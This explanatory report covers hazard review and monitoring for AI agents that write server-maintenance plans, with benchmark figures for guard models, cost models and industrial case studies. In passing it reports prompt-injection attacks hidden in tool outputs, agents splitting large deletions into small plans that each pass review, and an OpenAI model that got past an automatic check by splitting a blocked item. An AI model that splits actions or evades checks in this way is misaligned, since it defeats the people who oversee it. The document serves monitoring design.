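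In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an even smaller model on pairs of runs that are identical up to one step, where one run has a safe action and the other an unsafe one. They also included harmless uses of the same tools so that the model wouldn't learn to flag a tool by its name. During training, they gave more weight to safe or unsafe actions, depending on which the model was currently judging less accurately.

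Each check took 0.6 seconds. On AgentDojo, a set of office and banking tasks with planted instructions, the attack success rate fell from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On a third set, which tests whether agents refuse openly harmful requests, the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 71% to 53%.

The researchers reviewed all 575 errors that the model made on recorded cases. Of the 307 false alarms, 44% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, which is a problem for a company whose agent routinely deletes databases. Another 26% involved something suspicious that the agent had handled safely. The 268 misses were more varied. In 47 of them, the risk built up over several steps, as it does in the migration.

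### Predicting risk without a written review

A language model that writes out its reasoning is slow, so *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to turn the text of each step into a list of numbers. A small neural network then updates a fixed-size summary of the run so far and predicts how the proposed action would change it. From this prediction it calculates one score for immediate danger and another for danger building up over the next few steps. It tracks the second score both as a running average and as an average over the most recent steps.

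The program combines these three values so that any one of them can make the combined score high. If they are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and all have full weight, the combined score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.5. The program allows, holds or blocks the action depending on the scores.

DreamGuard is extremely fast, but its accuracy varies a lot between tests:

| Test | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Delay per check |
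|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 3.7% | 3.7% | 27 milliseconds |
| AgentDojo | 23.1% | 29.4% | 34 milliseconds |
| Agent Security Bench | 25.8% | 13.6% | 23 milliseconds |
| ASSE-Security | 22.8% | 9.8% | 16 milliseconds |

Lin and colleagues trained the program and set its alarm thresholds on other runs from SafetyDrift, so the first row shows how it performs on familiar kinds of runs. The other rows better indicate how such a reviewer would perform on a company's own servers. The first row probably also rests on very few cases. All the miss and false alarm rates reported for SafetyDrift, including those of the rival systems, are multiples of 1/27, which suggests 27 hazardous and 27 safe runs. One false alarm in 27 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 19%. For the server company, that range corresponds to between 5 and 950 false alarms a day.

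Slower checks were not more accurate in this comparison. GuardAgent, which reasons in language, took 5 to 7 seconds per check and missed between 11% and 56% of the hazardous runs. SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds and missed between 62% and 85%. However, DreamGuard's developers ran these tests, and the older systems may do better on the tasks they were built for.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses no language-model reviewer. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. A program then counts how often each combination of facts is followed by each other combination in recorded runs. In one example, a robot was in the kitchen with the stove off in 184 cases and turned the stove on in 31 of them.

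These counts give the probability that the robot will stay safe. Suppose the robot has left the kitchen with the stove on. Each minute, there is a 45% chance that it returns, a 5% chance that the pot boils dry, and a 50% chance that nothing changes. The chance that the pot boils dry before the robot returns is 5/(5 + 45), or 10%. If the operator wants at least a 95% chance of staying safe, the monitor has to intervene as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen.

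In simulated households, ProbGuard cut unsafe behaviour by 65% when it sent the robot a warning, and task completion stayed at 80% of its usual level. Stopping the robot instead cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the robot completed fewer tasks. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds. ProbGuard is closer to execution monitoring than to plan review and, like the bow-tie diagrams for cars, uses only the facts that experts chose.

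### Half of the test cases are hazardous

The tests of these reviewers contain a far higher share of hazards than real work does. All 2,040 of TRIAD's attack cases contain an attack. Lin and colleagues also ran a live test of DreamGuard with 100 cases, 48 of them unsafe. Zheng and colleagues checked StepGuard on 100 hand-labelled runs, 50 of them unsafe. They say that unsafe runs are rare in real use, which is why they had to generate their training data. In the example of the server company, 0.2% of plans are hazardous, 1/250 of the share in the StepGuard test.

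On those 100 runs, StepGuard missed 12% of the unsafe ones and flagged 24% of the safe ones, so 44 of its 56 alarms (79%) were correct. At the same error rates, the server company would get about 1,200 alarms a day, and 9 of them would be correct.

Zheng and colleagues also compared other reviewers, and their error rates make the trade-off plain. The last two columns apply these rates to 5,000 plans with 10 hazardous ones:

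| Reviewer | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Alarms a day | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 1.2% | 73.5% | 3,678 | 0.3% |
| ShieldAgent | 3.6% | 57.7% | 2,889 | 0.3% |
| TS-Guard | 25.3% | 5.6% | 287 | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a general model | 77.8% | 1.1% | 57 | 3.9% |

This arithmetic probably makes the reviewers look worse than they are, because the safe cases in a benchmark are often hard ones. In the StepGuard test, 25 of the 50 safe runs contained an attack that had failed, and the other 25 were ordinary. StepGuard raised 12 false alarms on the 50 safe runs. Its false alarm rate on the ordinary runs would be zero if all 12 were on runs with a failed attack, and 48% if none were. The published figures don't show how the 12 were divided.

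The company can measure its own false alarm rate fairly easily because it has thousands of safe plans a day to test on. To set their thresholds, Lin and colleagues record the highest score in each of a number of safe runs, then pick a limit that only a chosen share of those runs would have exceeded. With this method, a target false alarm rate of 0.18% requires at least 555 safe plans, which the agent writes in less than three hours. The guarantee holds only as long as future plans resemble those in the sample.

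The miss rate is much harder to measure, because hazardous plans are rare and nobody knows which of the approved plans were hazardous. The benchmarks can't provide this rate either, because most of their hazards come from attackers or users with bad intentions. The hazard in the migration plan comes from the agent's mistake of putting the backup on the wrong disk.

### Do the planner and the reviewer make different mistakes?

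Reviewing a plan is most useful if the reviewer's errors are independent of the planner's, and it adds little if the reviewer tends to err on the same plans as the planner.

Even a single reviewer's miss rate can be misleading for this reason. Suppose a reviewer misses 2% of obvious hazards and 55% of obscure ones. In a test where 85% of the hazards are obvious, it misses about 10% overall. But a competent planner avoids most obvious hazards, so perhaps 80% of those left in its plans are obscure. The reviewer then misses about 44% of them and lets through more than four hazardous plans a day instead of one.

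There is good evidence that language models share errors. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. So using a reviewer model from another company helps less than one might hope, and may help less as models improve.

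Multiple-choice questions are a long way from plan review. The results of Sun and colleagues are closer, although they didn't set out to study this. These are their figures for attacks hidden in the output of a tool:

| Agent | Attacks that succeed without a reviewer | With TRIAD | Share of successful attacks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.5% | 6.1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 6.1% | 93% |
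| Kimi 2.5 | 60.2% | 7.7% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.4% | 11.4% | 59% |

The reviewer reduced successful attacks by the smallest proportion for GPT-5.1, the agent that resisted attacks best without a reviewer. This would be expected if attacks that fool a good planner also tend to fool the reviewer. But shared blind spots alone wouldn't explain why, with the reviewer in place, more attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 than against the weaker agents. GPT-5.1 may, for example, have responded differently to the reviewer's objections. The reviewer is a Qwen model and did very well with the Qwen agent, so there is no sign here that sharing a model family did any harm.

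A review can still help, even if the reviewer is the same model answering a different question, because an agent that is busy with a task evidently fails to use much of what it knows. Researchers reported in 2025 that agents knew about more than 98% of the risks in a set of tasks when asked about them directly. They recognised the same risks less often in the record of a run, and when they carried out the tasks themselves, they avoided the risky action in fewer than 26% of cases. A separate critic that examined each proposed action cut the number of risky actions by about half.

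The two findings are consistent if planners make two kinds of mistake. Almost any second look can catch mistakes of inattention, but a reviewer with the same knowledge as the planner will repeat mistakes of ignorance. The planner probably missed the conflict between steps 2 and 10 through inattention, since all the facts are in the plan. The planner didn't know about the billing program, and no choice of model would help if the planner and the reviewer both rely on a server inventory that omits it. The reviewer needs a source of information that the planner didn't use, such as a list of the connections currently open on server A.

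A reviewer can also adopt the planner's mistakes by reading its explanations. If the agent writes that the backup is safe, the reviewer may accept this without checking. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a classifier that reviews its actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own commentary from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision, but this also removes some useful context.

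### The Citigroup basket

People make different mistakes from language models. For example, they get used to alarms. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the number into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended value. Two British regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), described what followed in notices published in 2024.

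The bank's system produced 711 alerts, of which the trader could see 18 at once, and there were 65 hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The hard blocks stopped part of the basket. The trader overrode the other warnings without having to scroll down and read them. A trading algorithm then began to sell the rest in small portions and had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges by the time the trader cancelled the order.

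The two regulators' notices give the same figures for the basket and for the shares sold, but different figures for how much of the basket the controls blocked and how much they passed on. This is most likely because an order goes through several controls in turn, so the amount blocked depends on how many of them are counted.

The system flagged the hazardous order hundreds of times, so by error rate it hardly failed. But the alerts covered the basket piece by piece, which made it easy to overlook the basket's total size, the fact that mattered most. The FCA criticised the bank for having no hard block that would have rejected the entire basket. A single line showing the total value might have been enough of a warning, particularly if the trader had been required to retype it.

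A language-model reviewer can easily repeat this mistake. If it attaches twenty objections to every plan, and nineteen are about things like missing comments in a script, the person who approves the plan may never read the one about the backup. So the number of objections in each alarm matters, as well as the number of alarms.

### Habitual approval

People also miss a larger share of hazards when hazards are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage at airports. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Hazards in the company's queue are five times rarer than tools were in the 1% condition. A test set with equal shares of safe and hazardous plans would therefore underestimate the share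 of hazards that a person misses in the queue.

Coding agents, which ask their users for permission before running a command or changing a file, are now the largest trial of human approval. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of these requests. It also found that experienced users let the agent run without asking for permission in more than 40% of sessions, and new users in about 20%.

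The 93% approval rate is weak evidence by itself that people click without reading, although it is often taken as proof. If only 0.2% of the requests were hazardous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of all requests. Many of the refusals may also have nothing to do with safety, because the user wanted something else. Showing that approval has become a habit would require measuring how many hazardous requests users approve. The best evidence that approval becomes a habit comes from other settings, such as construction sites where workers filled in their safety cards in advance.

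The move to automatic approval is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Some of them have apparently switched from approving each step to monitoring execution, which is reasonable as long as the steps can be undone.

Anthropic has since offered a classifier that takes over most of the approvals. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions only. Together, the two stages raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. Because there were only 52 real cases of agents going too far, the true miss rate for such cases could be from about 8% to 30%.

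The false alarm rate is much lower than those in the academic tests, no doubt partly because Anthropic measured it on ordinary work. But the rate is per action, so a ten-step plan would have about a 4% chance of at least one false alarm. The server company would then see false alarms on roughly 200 safe plans a day, still more than in the example at the beginning.

A second stage can improve on this if its errors differ from those of the first. If an engineer or another model rechecked the 159 alarms in the example, confirming 90% of the true ones and clearing 95% of the false ones, about 16 alarms would remain, and half of them would be true. However, the company would then miss almost two hazardous plans a day instead of one.

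The company can estimate any reviewer's miss rate, human or model, by planting hazardous plans in the queue, as airports do with images of weapons on X-ray screens. The agent must not be able to carry out the planted plans. Ten a day would give 300 a month, enough to measure a miss rate of 10% to within about three and a half percentage points. They would also double the share of plans in the queue that are hazardous, which may keep human reviewers more alert. But the company can plant only hazards that somebody has already thought of, so a reviewer could catch all 300 and still approve a plan with an unforeseen hazard, such as deleting a database that the billing program needs.

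## Hazards that arise between plans

An interaction hazard exists when several plans are each acceptable alone but their combined effect can lead to harm. A reviewer who judges every plan correctly on its own could still miss such a hazard. Interaction hazards take three forms: conflict, accumulation and splitting.

### Three cases on the company's servers

In a conflict, one plan removes something that another relies on. The company has two backup servers, C and D, and at least one of them must always be running. When a security update comes out for both, the agent writes a plan to take C offline from 9:00 to 10:00 and another to take D offline from 9:30 to 10:30. At 8:50 the reviewer checks the plan for C, finds D running and approves the plan. A minute later the reviewer checks the plan for D, finds C running and approves that plan too. Both observations were correct, but from 9:30 to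 10:00 the company has no backup server running.

The same security update prompts both plans, so they tend to arrive together, just as rain can weaken two of a car's safety barriers at once. If each server instead went offline for one hour a month at a random time, the two outages would overlap about once in 30 years.

Accumulation occurs when many plans each use a small amount of the same resource and together exhaust it. The backup disk has 2,000 gigabytes free, and each plan may write up to 50 gigabytes of temporary copies to it. One morning the reviewer approves 60 plans that will each write 40 gigabytes that afternoon. Every plan is within its limit, and the disk still has 2,000 gigabytes free at each review. The fiftieth plan fills the disk, and that night's backup fails.

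Splitting means dividing a large action into smaller ones that each pass review. Suppose a person has to approve any plan that deletes more than 100 gigabytes, and an agent has to clear out a 900-gigabyte archive. The agent can avoid needing approval by writing ten plans that delete 90 gigabytes each. It can do this without bad intentions. If a reviewer returns a plan with the objection "deletes too much data," the agent may well respond by writing smaller plans.

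### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil platform in the North Sea, about 180 km from Aberdeen. On 6 July 1988 it exploded and burned, and 167 people died, two of them rescuers. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarises the findings of Lord Cullen's public inquiry, and the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018) has more on the work permits involved. The events went roughly like this:

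1. The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that includes propane and butane. Pump B was running and pump A was out of service. One permit covered an overhaul of pump A, which nobody had started. Another covered a test of its relief valve, which opens if the pressure gets too high.
2. A crew removed the valve, covered the open pipe with a metal plate and took the valve to the workshop. When they wanted to put it back, no lifting equipment was available, so they suspended the permit until the next day.
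3. At the change of shift, staff discussed the pump but not the valve.
4. Pump B failed at about 21:45, according to BTW Media. The operators knew about the overhaul permit but not the valve permit, so they reconnected pump A's power and started it.
5. Condensate leaked from the plate, which was hard to see from the pump, and exploded at about 22:00. The leak may have amounted to as little as 30 kg.

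Cullen had to infer much of this, because the fire destroyed most of the evidence and none of the platform's senior managers survived. He considered it the most probable explanation.

Neither permit referred to the other, and staff had probably filed one in the control room and the other in the Safety Office. The unfinished valve job conflicted with the restart, which nobody had planned when the day began. Comparing the two permits in the morning would not have been enough, because the overhaul and the valve test didn't conflict with each other. Someone had to compare the restart with every job still open, including the suspended one.

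A second conflict on the platform involved the diesel fire pumps. Staff had switched them to manual so that divers working in the water would not be drawn into the intakes, but every other job on the platform relied on the pumps starting automatically in a fire. After the explosion, nobody could reach the pumps to start them. They might not have helped much, since a test two months earlier had found about half of the sprinkler heads in the worst-hit module blocked.

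The danger also crossed company boundaries. Pipelines connected Piper Alpha to other platforms, whose managers knew that something was wrong but expected to be told if they needed to shut down. The explosion had cut communications, and the other platforms took 30 to 60 minutes to shut down.

### Simultaneous operations

Oil and chemical companies use the term "simultaneous operations", or SIMOPS, for activities that happen at the same time in the same area and could conflict. Sakhalin Energy, an oil and gas company, applies its permit rules to any work that could make another hazardous operation less safe, or that another operation could make less safe.

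HSE advises plants to link related permits and display them together, so that staff can see which equipment is isolated or under maintenance. The IChemE Safety Centre describes a lockable board that holds the permits and the keys to the lockboxes that contain the keys to isolated equipment. Anyone who needs a key to restart a pump therefore has to go to the board where the permits hang.

Platforms already issued permits from one place so that jobs wouldn't conflict, as Oil & Gas Journal (1990) explained in its report on Cullen's findings. This protects people only if the permits stay there until the equipment is whole again. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, most permit systems now generally work as designed, but a common shortcoming is a missing signature for the return of the equipment. Without that signature, the next shift can't tell from the permit whether the job is finished.

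Simultaneous operations are easier to control in a plant than on servers because operators can look for conflicts within a physical area. For example, an operator can walk around a pump to check whether anyone is welding nearby. Two server plans may conflict even if their machines are in different countries, so somebody has to know which programs depend on which machines.

### Parent and child orders

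Traders routinely split large orders. An algorithm that has to buy 40,000 shares at €20 might send 80 "child" orders for 500 shares each, because a single order for €800,000 could push up the price. ESMA says limits on the child orders alone are not sufficient. It expects firms to apply volume or value limits to the parent order and to each child order, and to check the running total of the child orders against the parent.

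With invented limits, each check stops a different error:

| Error | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| The customer's order has an extra zero | The parent order is worth €8 million, and its limit is €1 million |
| The algorithm cuts a slice ten times too large | The child order is worth €100,000, and its limit is €50,000 |
| The algorithm keeps buying after it has finished | The 81st child order takes the total to 40,500 shares, 500 more than the parent order |

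The running total guards against the kind of endless loop that Knight Capital's router got into.

For the server agent, the natural parent is the task that somebody gave it. A limit of 100 gigabytes per task would stop the archive deletion at the second plan. A daily limit of 500 gigabytes would stop it only at the sixth, and the agent could delete the other half the next morning. The program that hands out tasks should attach the task's number to each plan, because an agent that chose its own numbers could split a deletion across several of them.

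Task totals don't help with the full backup disk, since the 60 plans may belong to 60 unrelated tasks. The company also needs a total for the disk that includes the space approved plans will use. If the program counts only what is already on the disk, all 60 plans pass.

### Why the usual analyses miss these hazards

A design-time team can easily find the hazard with the backup servers, because asking when "take a server offline" is unsafe leads almost directly to the rule that the other backup server must be running. But the team doesn't know which plans will run at the same time. If plans take an hour on average, about 208 are running at any moment, and roughly a million pairs of plans overlap each day.

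The team could avoid some conflicts with a timetable, for example by allowing updates to C only on Tuesdays and to D only on Thursdays. Nobody would have to compare plans, but an urgent security update may have to wait nearly a week. The team could also make a table of which plan templates must never run together. With 100 templates, there are 5,050 pairs to consider, including pairs of plans from the same template. To apply the table, a program would still have to track which plans are running.

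Per-plan analysis usually covers one plan and the present state of the servers. At 8:51 that state doesn't include the plan to take C offline, because that plan hasn't started. A more intelligent reviewer would make the same mistake without the list of approved plans.

### A shared record of plans

The remedy is a record of all approved, running and suspended plans, against which a program checks each new one. For every plan it lists what the plan will change, what it relies on and how much of each limited resource it will use. At 8:51 it might contain:

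| Plan | Changes | Relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update C | C offline, 9:00–10:00 | D running | Approved |
| Copy customer files | 40 GB written to the backup disk | 40 GB free | Running |
| Test an old backup | Nothing | Last week's backup on D | Suspended |

The plan to update D conflicts with both "Update C", which relies on D, and the suspended test, which needs a file on D. The program can delay the update or ask a person whether the test still matters. It also has to check whether other plans would disrupt the new one, which relies on C, because another plan is about to take C offline.

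Much of the record can come from the lists of preconditions and effects that automated planners already use. It will still lack dependencies that nobody has written down, such as the billing program's reliance on server A. It must also include work by people, such as an engineer restarting a server by hand.

Checking the record for conflicts and adding a new plan to it have to be one indivisible step. Otherwise two reviewers can both read the record, find no conflict, and then add plans that may conflict with each other. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage, involving ordinary automation rather than AI, that shows what can happen when too much time passes between a check and the action that depends on it.

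On 19 October 2025, one program was producing plans for directing internet traffic to DynamoDB, a database service, and three others, called Enactors, were carrying out the plans independently. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but was then badly delayed. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The delayed Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its old one at the service's main address, and the second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, leaving the address empty. The automation couldn't repair it. Customers had trouble connecting for nearly three hours, and other services had problems until the following afternoon.

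Each Enactor was doing its normal job. AWS had a form of locking that kept two Enactors from updating the same address at the same moment. But the late Enactor had made its check only once, at the start, and the lock didn't keep that check current. Repeating the check as part of each update would probably have stopped the old plan.

### Delay and locking

A computer can compare a new plan with a few hundred others very quickly, but waiting for other plans to finish can take much longer. Suppose the company has 200 servers, and each plan locks one of them for an hour so that no other plan can use it. The 5,000 daily plans then need 5,000 server-hours, but the servers provide only 4,800 a day, so the queue grows by about 200 plans a day.

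If plans hold their locks for only ten minutes, during the steps that matter, each server is locked about 17% of the time. Roughly one plan in six has to wait, or more if many plans need the same few servers. The company can reduce waits further by letting any number of plans rely on a server at once and requiring exclusive access only when a plan changes it. Narrower locks, such as one on the orders database instead of all of server A, also help, but they require better knowledge of what depends on what.

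Locks can themselves cause deadlock. If one plan locks server A and waits for B while another locks B and waits for A, neither can continue. A program can prevent this by giving each plan either all its locks at the start or none, though the plan then holds some of them longer than it needs to.

A slow reviewer must not lock the record during a review. TRIAD would take 51 seconds to review a ten-step plan. If each review took that long and blocked all others, the company could approve only about 1,700 plans a day. It is better to leave the record unlocked and, after the review, have a program compare the plan with the roughly three plans that would have entered the record in the meantime.

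Plants have a similar bottleneck when permit requests pile up at the beginning of a shift. HSE suggests spreading the work out or providing more people to authorise permits at busy times. Adding authorisers makes it more likely that two of them will approve conflicting jobs, unless they all use the same record.

Someone also has to decide what happens to an agent's locks if the agent crashes. If the locks simply expire, the next plan may start on a half-finished job, which is close to what happened with pump A. If they never expire, the servers stay blocked. The program could release a lock only after checking that the server is in a known state, and call a person if it isn't. If the record fails, the agent has to stop or work unchecked. AWS kept its Enactors independent to avoid this kind of shared point of failure.

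### Monitoring sequences of actions

In 2026, AI developers were paying more attention to sequences of actions, mostly by a single agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked on its own for long periods and sometimes took steps that looked acceptable individually but led to an outcome nobody would have approved. In one case it got past an automatic check by splitting a blocked item in two.

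OpenAI paused the model's internal use and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI ran this test itself, and it provides little evidence of how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work.

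Some monitoring happens only after an agent's session ends. AI News reports that OpenAI has a language model review the complete record of each session and rate it within 30 minutes of the session's end. Such a review could find a deletion split across plans, but only after the data was gone.

Such a monitor could recognise the ten archive deletions if one agent made them in one session. It would probably miss the hazard in the backup server updates if two agents made them in separate sessions, because each session would show an agent checking that the other server was running and then installing an update.

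## Cost when plans come by the thousand

Four kinds of cost matter to the server company:

- the fixed cost of the design-time study, F for the first one and r for each repetition;
- the cost c of reviewing one plan;
- the cost of delay while a plan waits for its verdict;
- the cost of wrongly refused plans, such as an engineer's time spent on a safe plan that a reviewer flagged.

If the company repeats part of the study k times and the agent writes n plans, then

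cost of design-time analysis = F + k × r

cost of per-plan analysis = n × c

Delay and wrong refusals come on top. Unless they come from a named source, all the figures below are assumptions.

If the study takes four people three weeks, it uses 480 hours of their time. At ten minutes per plan, they could review 2,880 plans in those hours, little more than half of what the agent writes in a day. The study therefore takes fewer hours than having people review a single day's plans.

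At $100 an hour, the study costs $48,000. A language model that reviews a plan for five cents could review 960,000 plans for the same amount, and the agent would take 192 days to write that many.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| First study, 480 hours | $48,000 once |
| Repeating part of it, 96 hours | $9,600 each time |
| Human reviews of all plans | $83,000 a day |
| Model reviews of all plans | $250 a day |

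The 192-day figure excludes the cost of repeating the design-time analysis. If a change each month requires four people to spend three days redoing the affected part, those repetitions cost the company $9,600 a month, while model reviews cost about $7,600. The reviews would then stay cheaper however long the agent ran, unless it wrote more than about 6,300 plans a day.

### What the money buys

The comparison is seriously flawed because the two analyses don't provide the same protection. The study can't reveal the billing program, and a reviewer may approve a badly placed backup that a rule would have caught.

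Each analysis is better judged by what it adds to the other. Suppose 10 plans a day are hazardous, the team's rules stop 8 of them, and a model reviewer catches one of the remaining two. The reviews cost $250 a day. If the reviewer also flags 150 safe plans, as in the earlier example, engineers spend 25 hours on them, which costs another $2,500. The company then pays $2,750 to stop one hazardous plan, which is worthwhile if such a plan does more than $2,750 of damage on average. Human reviewers who caught both remaining plans would cost about $42,000 per hazardous plan.

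False alarms make up most of the $2,750. Each percentage point in the false-alarm rate costs the company about 17 cents per plan, more than three times the price of the review. A slower and more expensive model would be worth the money if it raised noticeably fewer false alarms.

When the team's rules block a safe plan and the agent can write an acceptable new one, the block costs a few cents. If the agent can't, and nobody does the migration by hand, the company keeps paying for server A.

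### The price of a model review

Providers charge for language models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. At an assumed $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, a reviewer that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs 4.5 cents per plan. A more thorough reviewer that looks up connections, reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 as it reasons costs 45 cents. At that price, the company would pay $2,250 a day, and the study would cost only as much as 21 days of reviews. So c depends heavily on how thorough the review is, and a five-cent review is fairly shallow.

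Research budgets suggest that these amounts are realistic. For *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) spent tens of dollars in total on several dozen complete STPA analyses and 300 shorter test responses.

### Queues for human reviewers

People who review plans cause delays that are much longer than the reviews themselves. In the simplest model of a queue, plans arrive at random for one reviewer, and the time each review takes also varies at random. The average time from a plan's arrival to its verdict is

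service time / (1 − utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. For a ten-minute review:

| Utilisation | Average time to a verdict |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 50 minutes |
| 90% | 100 minutes |
| 95% | 200 minutes |
| 99% | 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours |

The delay grows so fast because a reviewer can't save idle minutes for later. If no plan arrives for half an hour and then four arrive together, the half hour is lost and three plans have to wait. At 90% load, the reviewer has only six spare minutes an hour to catch up. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the average delay at 90% load would fall to 55 minutes, since no plan would get stuck behind an unusually long review.

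A large team with a shared queue does much better. With 35 reviewers on duty, who would be busy 99% of the time, the same model gives an average wait of 34 minutes before a review starts. With 39, the wait is less than a minute. Each day, the four extra reviewers cost $9,600 and save about 2,760 hours of waiting, so they are worth hiring if an hour's delay to a plan costs more than about $3.50.

Real plans don't arrive at random, however. A security update, which shouldn't wait, might prompt 200 plans at once. A team of 39 has spare time for only about 26 extra plans an hour, so it would need nearly eight hours to clear the backlog.

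Model reviews can run in parallel, up to the provider's limit, but people still have to deal with the alarms. With 159 alarms a day, as in the earlier example, one engineer on duty day and night would fall further behind every day. If two were on duty, an alarm would wait about four minutes.

### Cheaper studies with language models

Language models can also draft hazard analyses, which might reduce F. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that some vendors and consultants claim AI can cut the effort of safety certification by 60 to 80 percent. If the cost of the server team's study fell by as much, F would be between $9,600 and $19,200, enough to pay for 38 to 77 days of five-cent reviews.

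A workflow that Liang and Sin (2026) describe in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* drafts about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. At ten minutes a row, the team at the hexane plant would need more than 33 hours of meetings to write that many. But Liang and Sin had too little industrial data to check the rows against, and they intend the rows as a first draft for experts.

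Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same plant drawing, had each do the whole HAZOP alone, and compared the results with an expert worksheet. The cheapest model cost 1.1 cents per worksheet. All four worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' version, yet only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid, presumably because HAZOP rows share so much vocabulary that a wrong row can closely resemble a right one. The safeguards in the models' worksheets were mostly procedures for people to follow, not changes to the design.

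Models also have trouble judging how serious a hazard is. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses from real car projects. The fault was always unrequested drive force, and the models had to rate its risk under ISO 26262. They rated 14.9% of the cases that engineers had given safety level A, B or C as needing no safety level. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%.

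The engineers' ratings are also imperfect. Two engineers checked each case and agreed about 90% of the time, and a third settled the rest. Disagreement might explain part of the 14.9% but could hardly explain the 41.0%. A team that used the better of the two methods without checking its results would still miss about one in seven hazards that need safety measures.

Tetteh and colleagues address a simpler failure, in which a model skips part of the job. Their STPA tool creates a box for each of the four questions about every control action, and the model has to fill it in or explain why the question doesn't apply. For the server agent, these would be the same 160 boxes as before. Even so, on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183 unsafe control actions per system and GPT-4o only 45. This may be partly because the model itself draws up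 the control structure at an earlier step, so it can leave out control actions along with all their boxes. The longer list isn't necessarily better, because no safety engineers independently scored the results.

The researchers also applied STPA to the tool itself. They found hazards such as unlogged model calls, reports e-mailed with unresolved errors, and doctored system descriptions that steer the analysis. The tool now e-mails a report only after its automatic checks find no errors or an engineer gives a written reason. When a model's answers broke off in eight of the boxes, the tool entered "not applicable" and recorded the problem. An engineer who didn't check the record could mistake this for a finding of no hazard.

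Engineers could in principle correct all these errors, but Siddique argues that a draft makes people worse at finding what it lacks. Checking a row on the page is a limited task with visible progress, while looking for a missing hazard is open-ended. He estimates that engineers who start from a model's draft spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking it. They may also doubt a hazard they found themselves if the model didn't list it. His argument is theoretical and hasn't been tested by experiment in this work, and his figures are estimates, but it builds on a good deal of research into how people rely on automation.

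His remedies include having the engineers do their own analysis first and then ask the model what they missed. This could well find more hazards, but it saves very little of the 480 hours. Some experimental evidence from a similar task suggests the saving may be small anyway. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), people who inspected software requirements with ChatGPT took about as long as they did without it.

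Models may reduce r more than F. Tetteh and colleagues' tool can list the differences between two analyses, so after a change the engineers could concentrate on what is new. But some of the differences would be noise. In three runs on the same system description, Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 253 unsafe control actions, with a standard deviation of 17.

### Does approving every change make it safer?

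Long before AI agents existed, IT departments had to decide which changes deserve a review. Many follow ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services. It distinguishes normal changes, which somebody assesses and authorises each time, from emergency changes and standard changes. A standard change is a low-risk routine that the department has authorised in advance. According to BMC, a software company, it needs a full risk assessment only when somebody creates or modifies its procedure.

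A standard change is therefore a plan template with a design-time analysis. If the server team spreads its 480 hours over 100 templates, each gets 4.8 hours, which is as long as 29 human reviews take. A template that the agent uses 50 times a day saves that much review time within a day. One used twice a year would take more than 14 years to do so, so the team should leave rare jobs to individual review. If the alternative is a five-cent model review, a template has to be used 9,600 times to pay for itself.

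It is harder to say whether approval makes changes that aren't standard any safer. *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) is an influential survey of people who build and run software, by DORA, a research group at Google Cloud. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that this kind of approval is associated with fewer failed changes.

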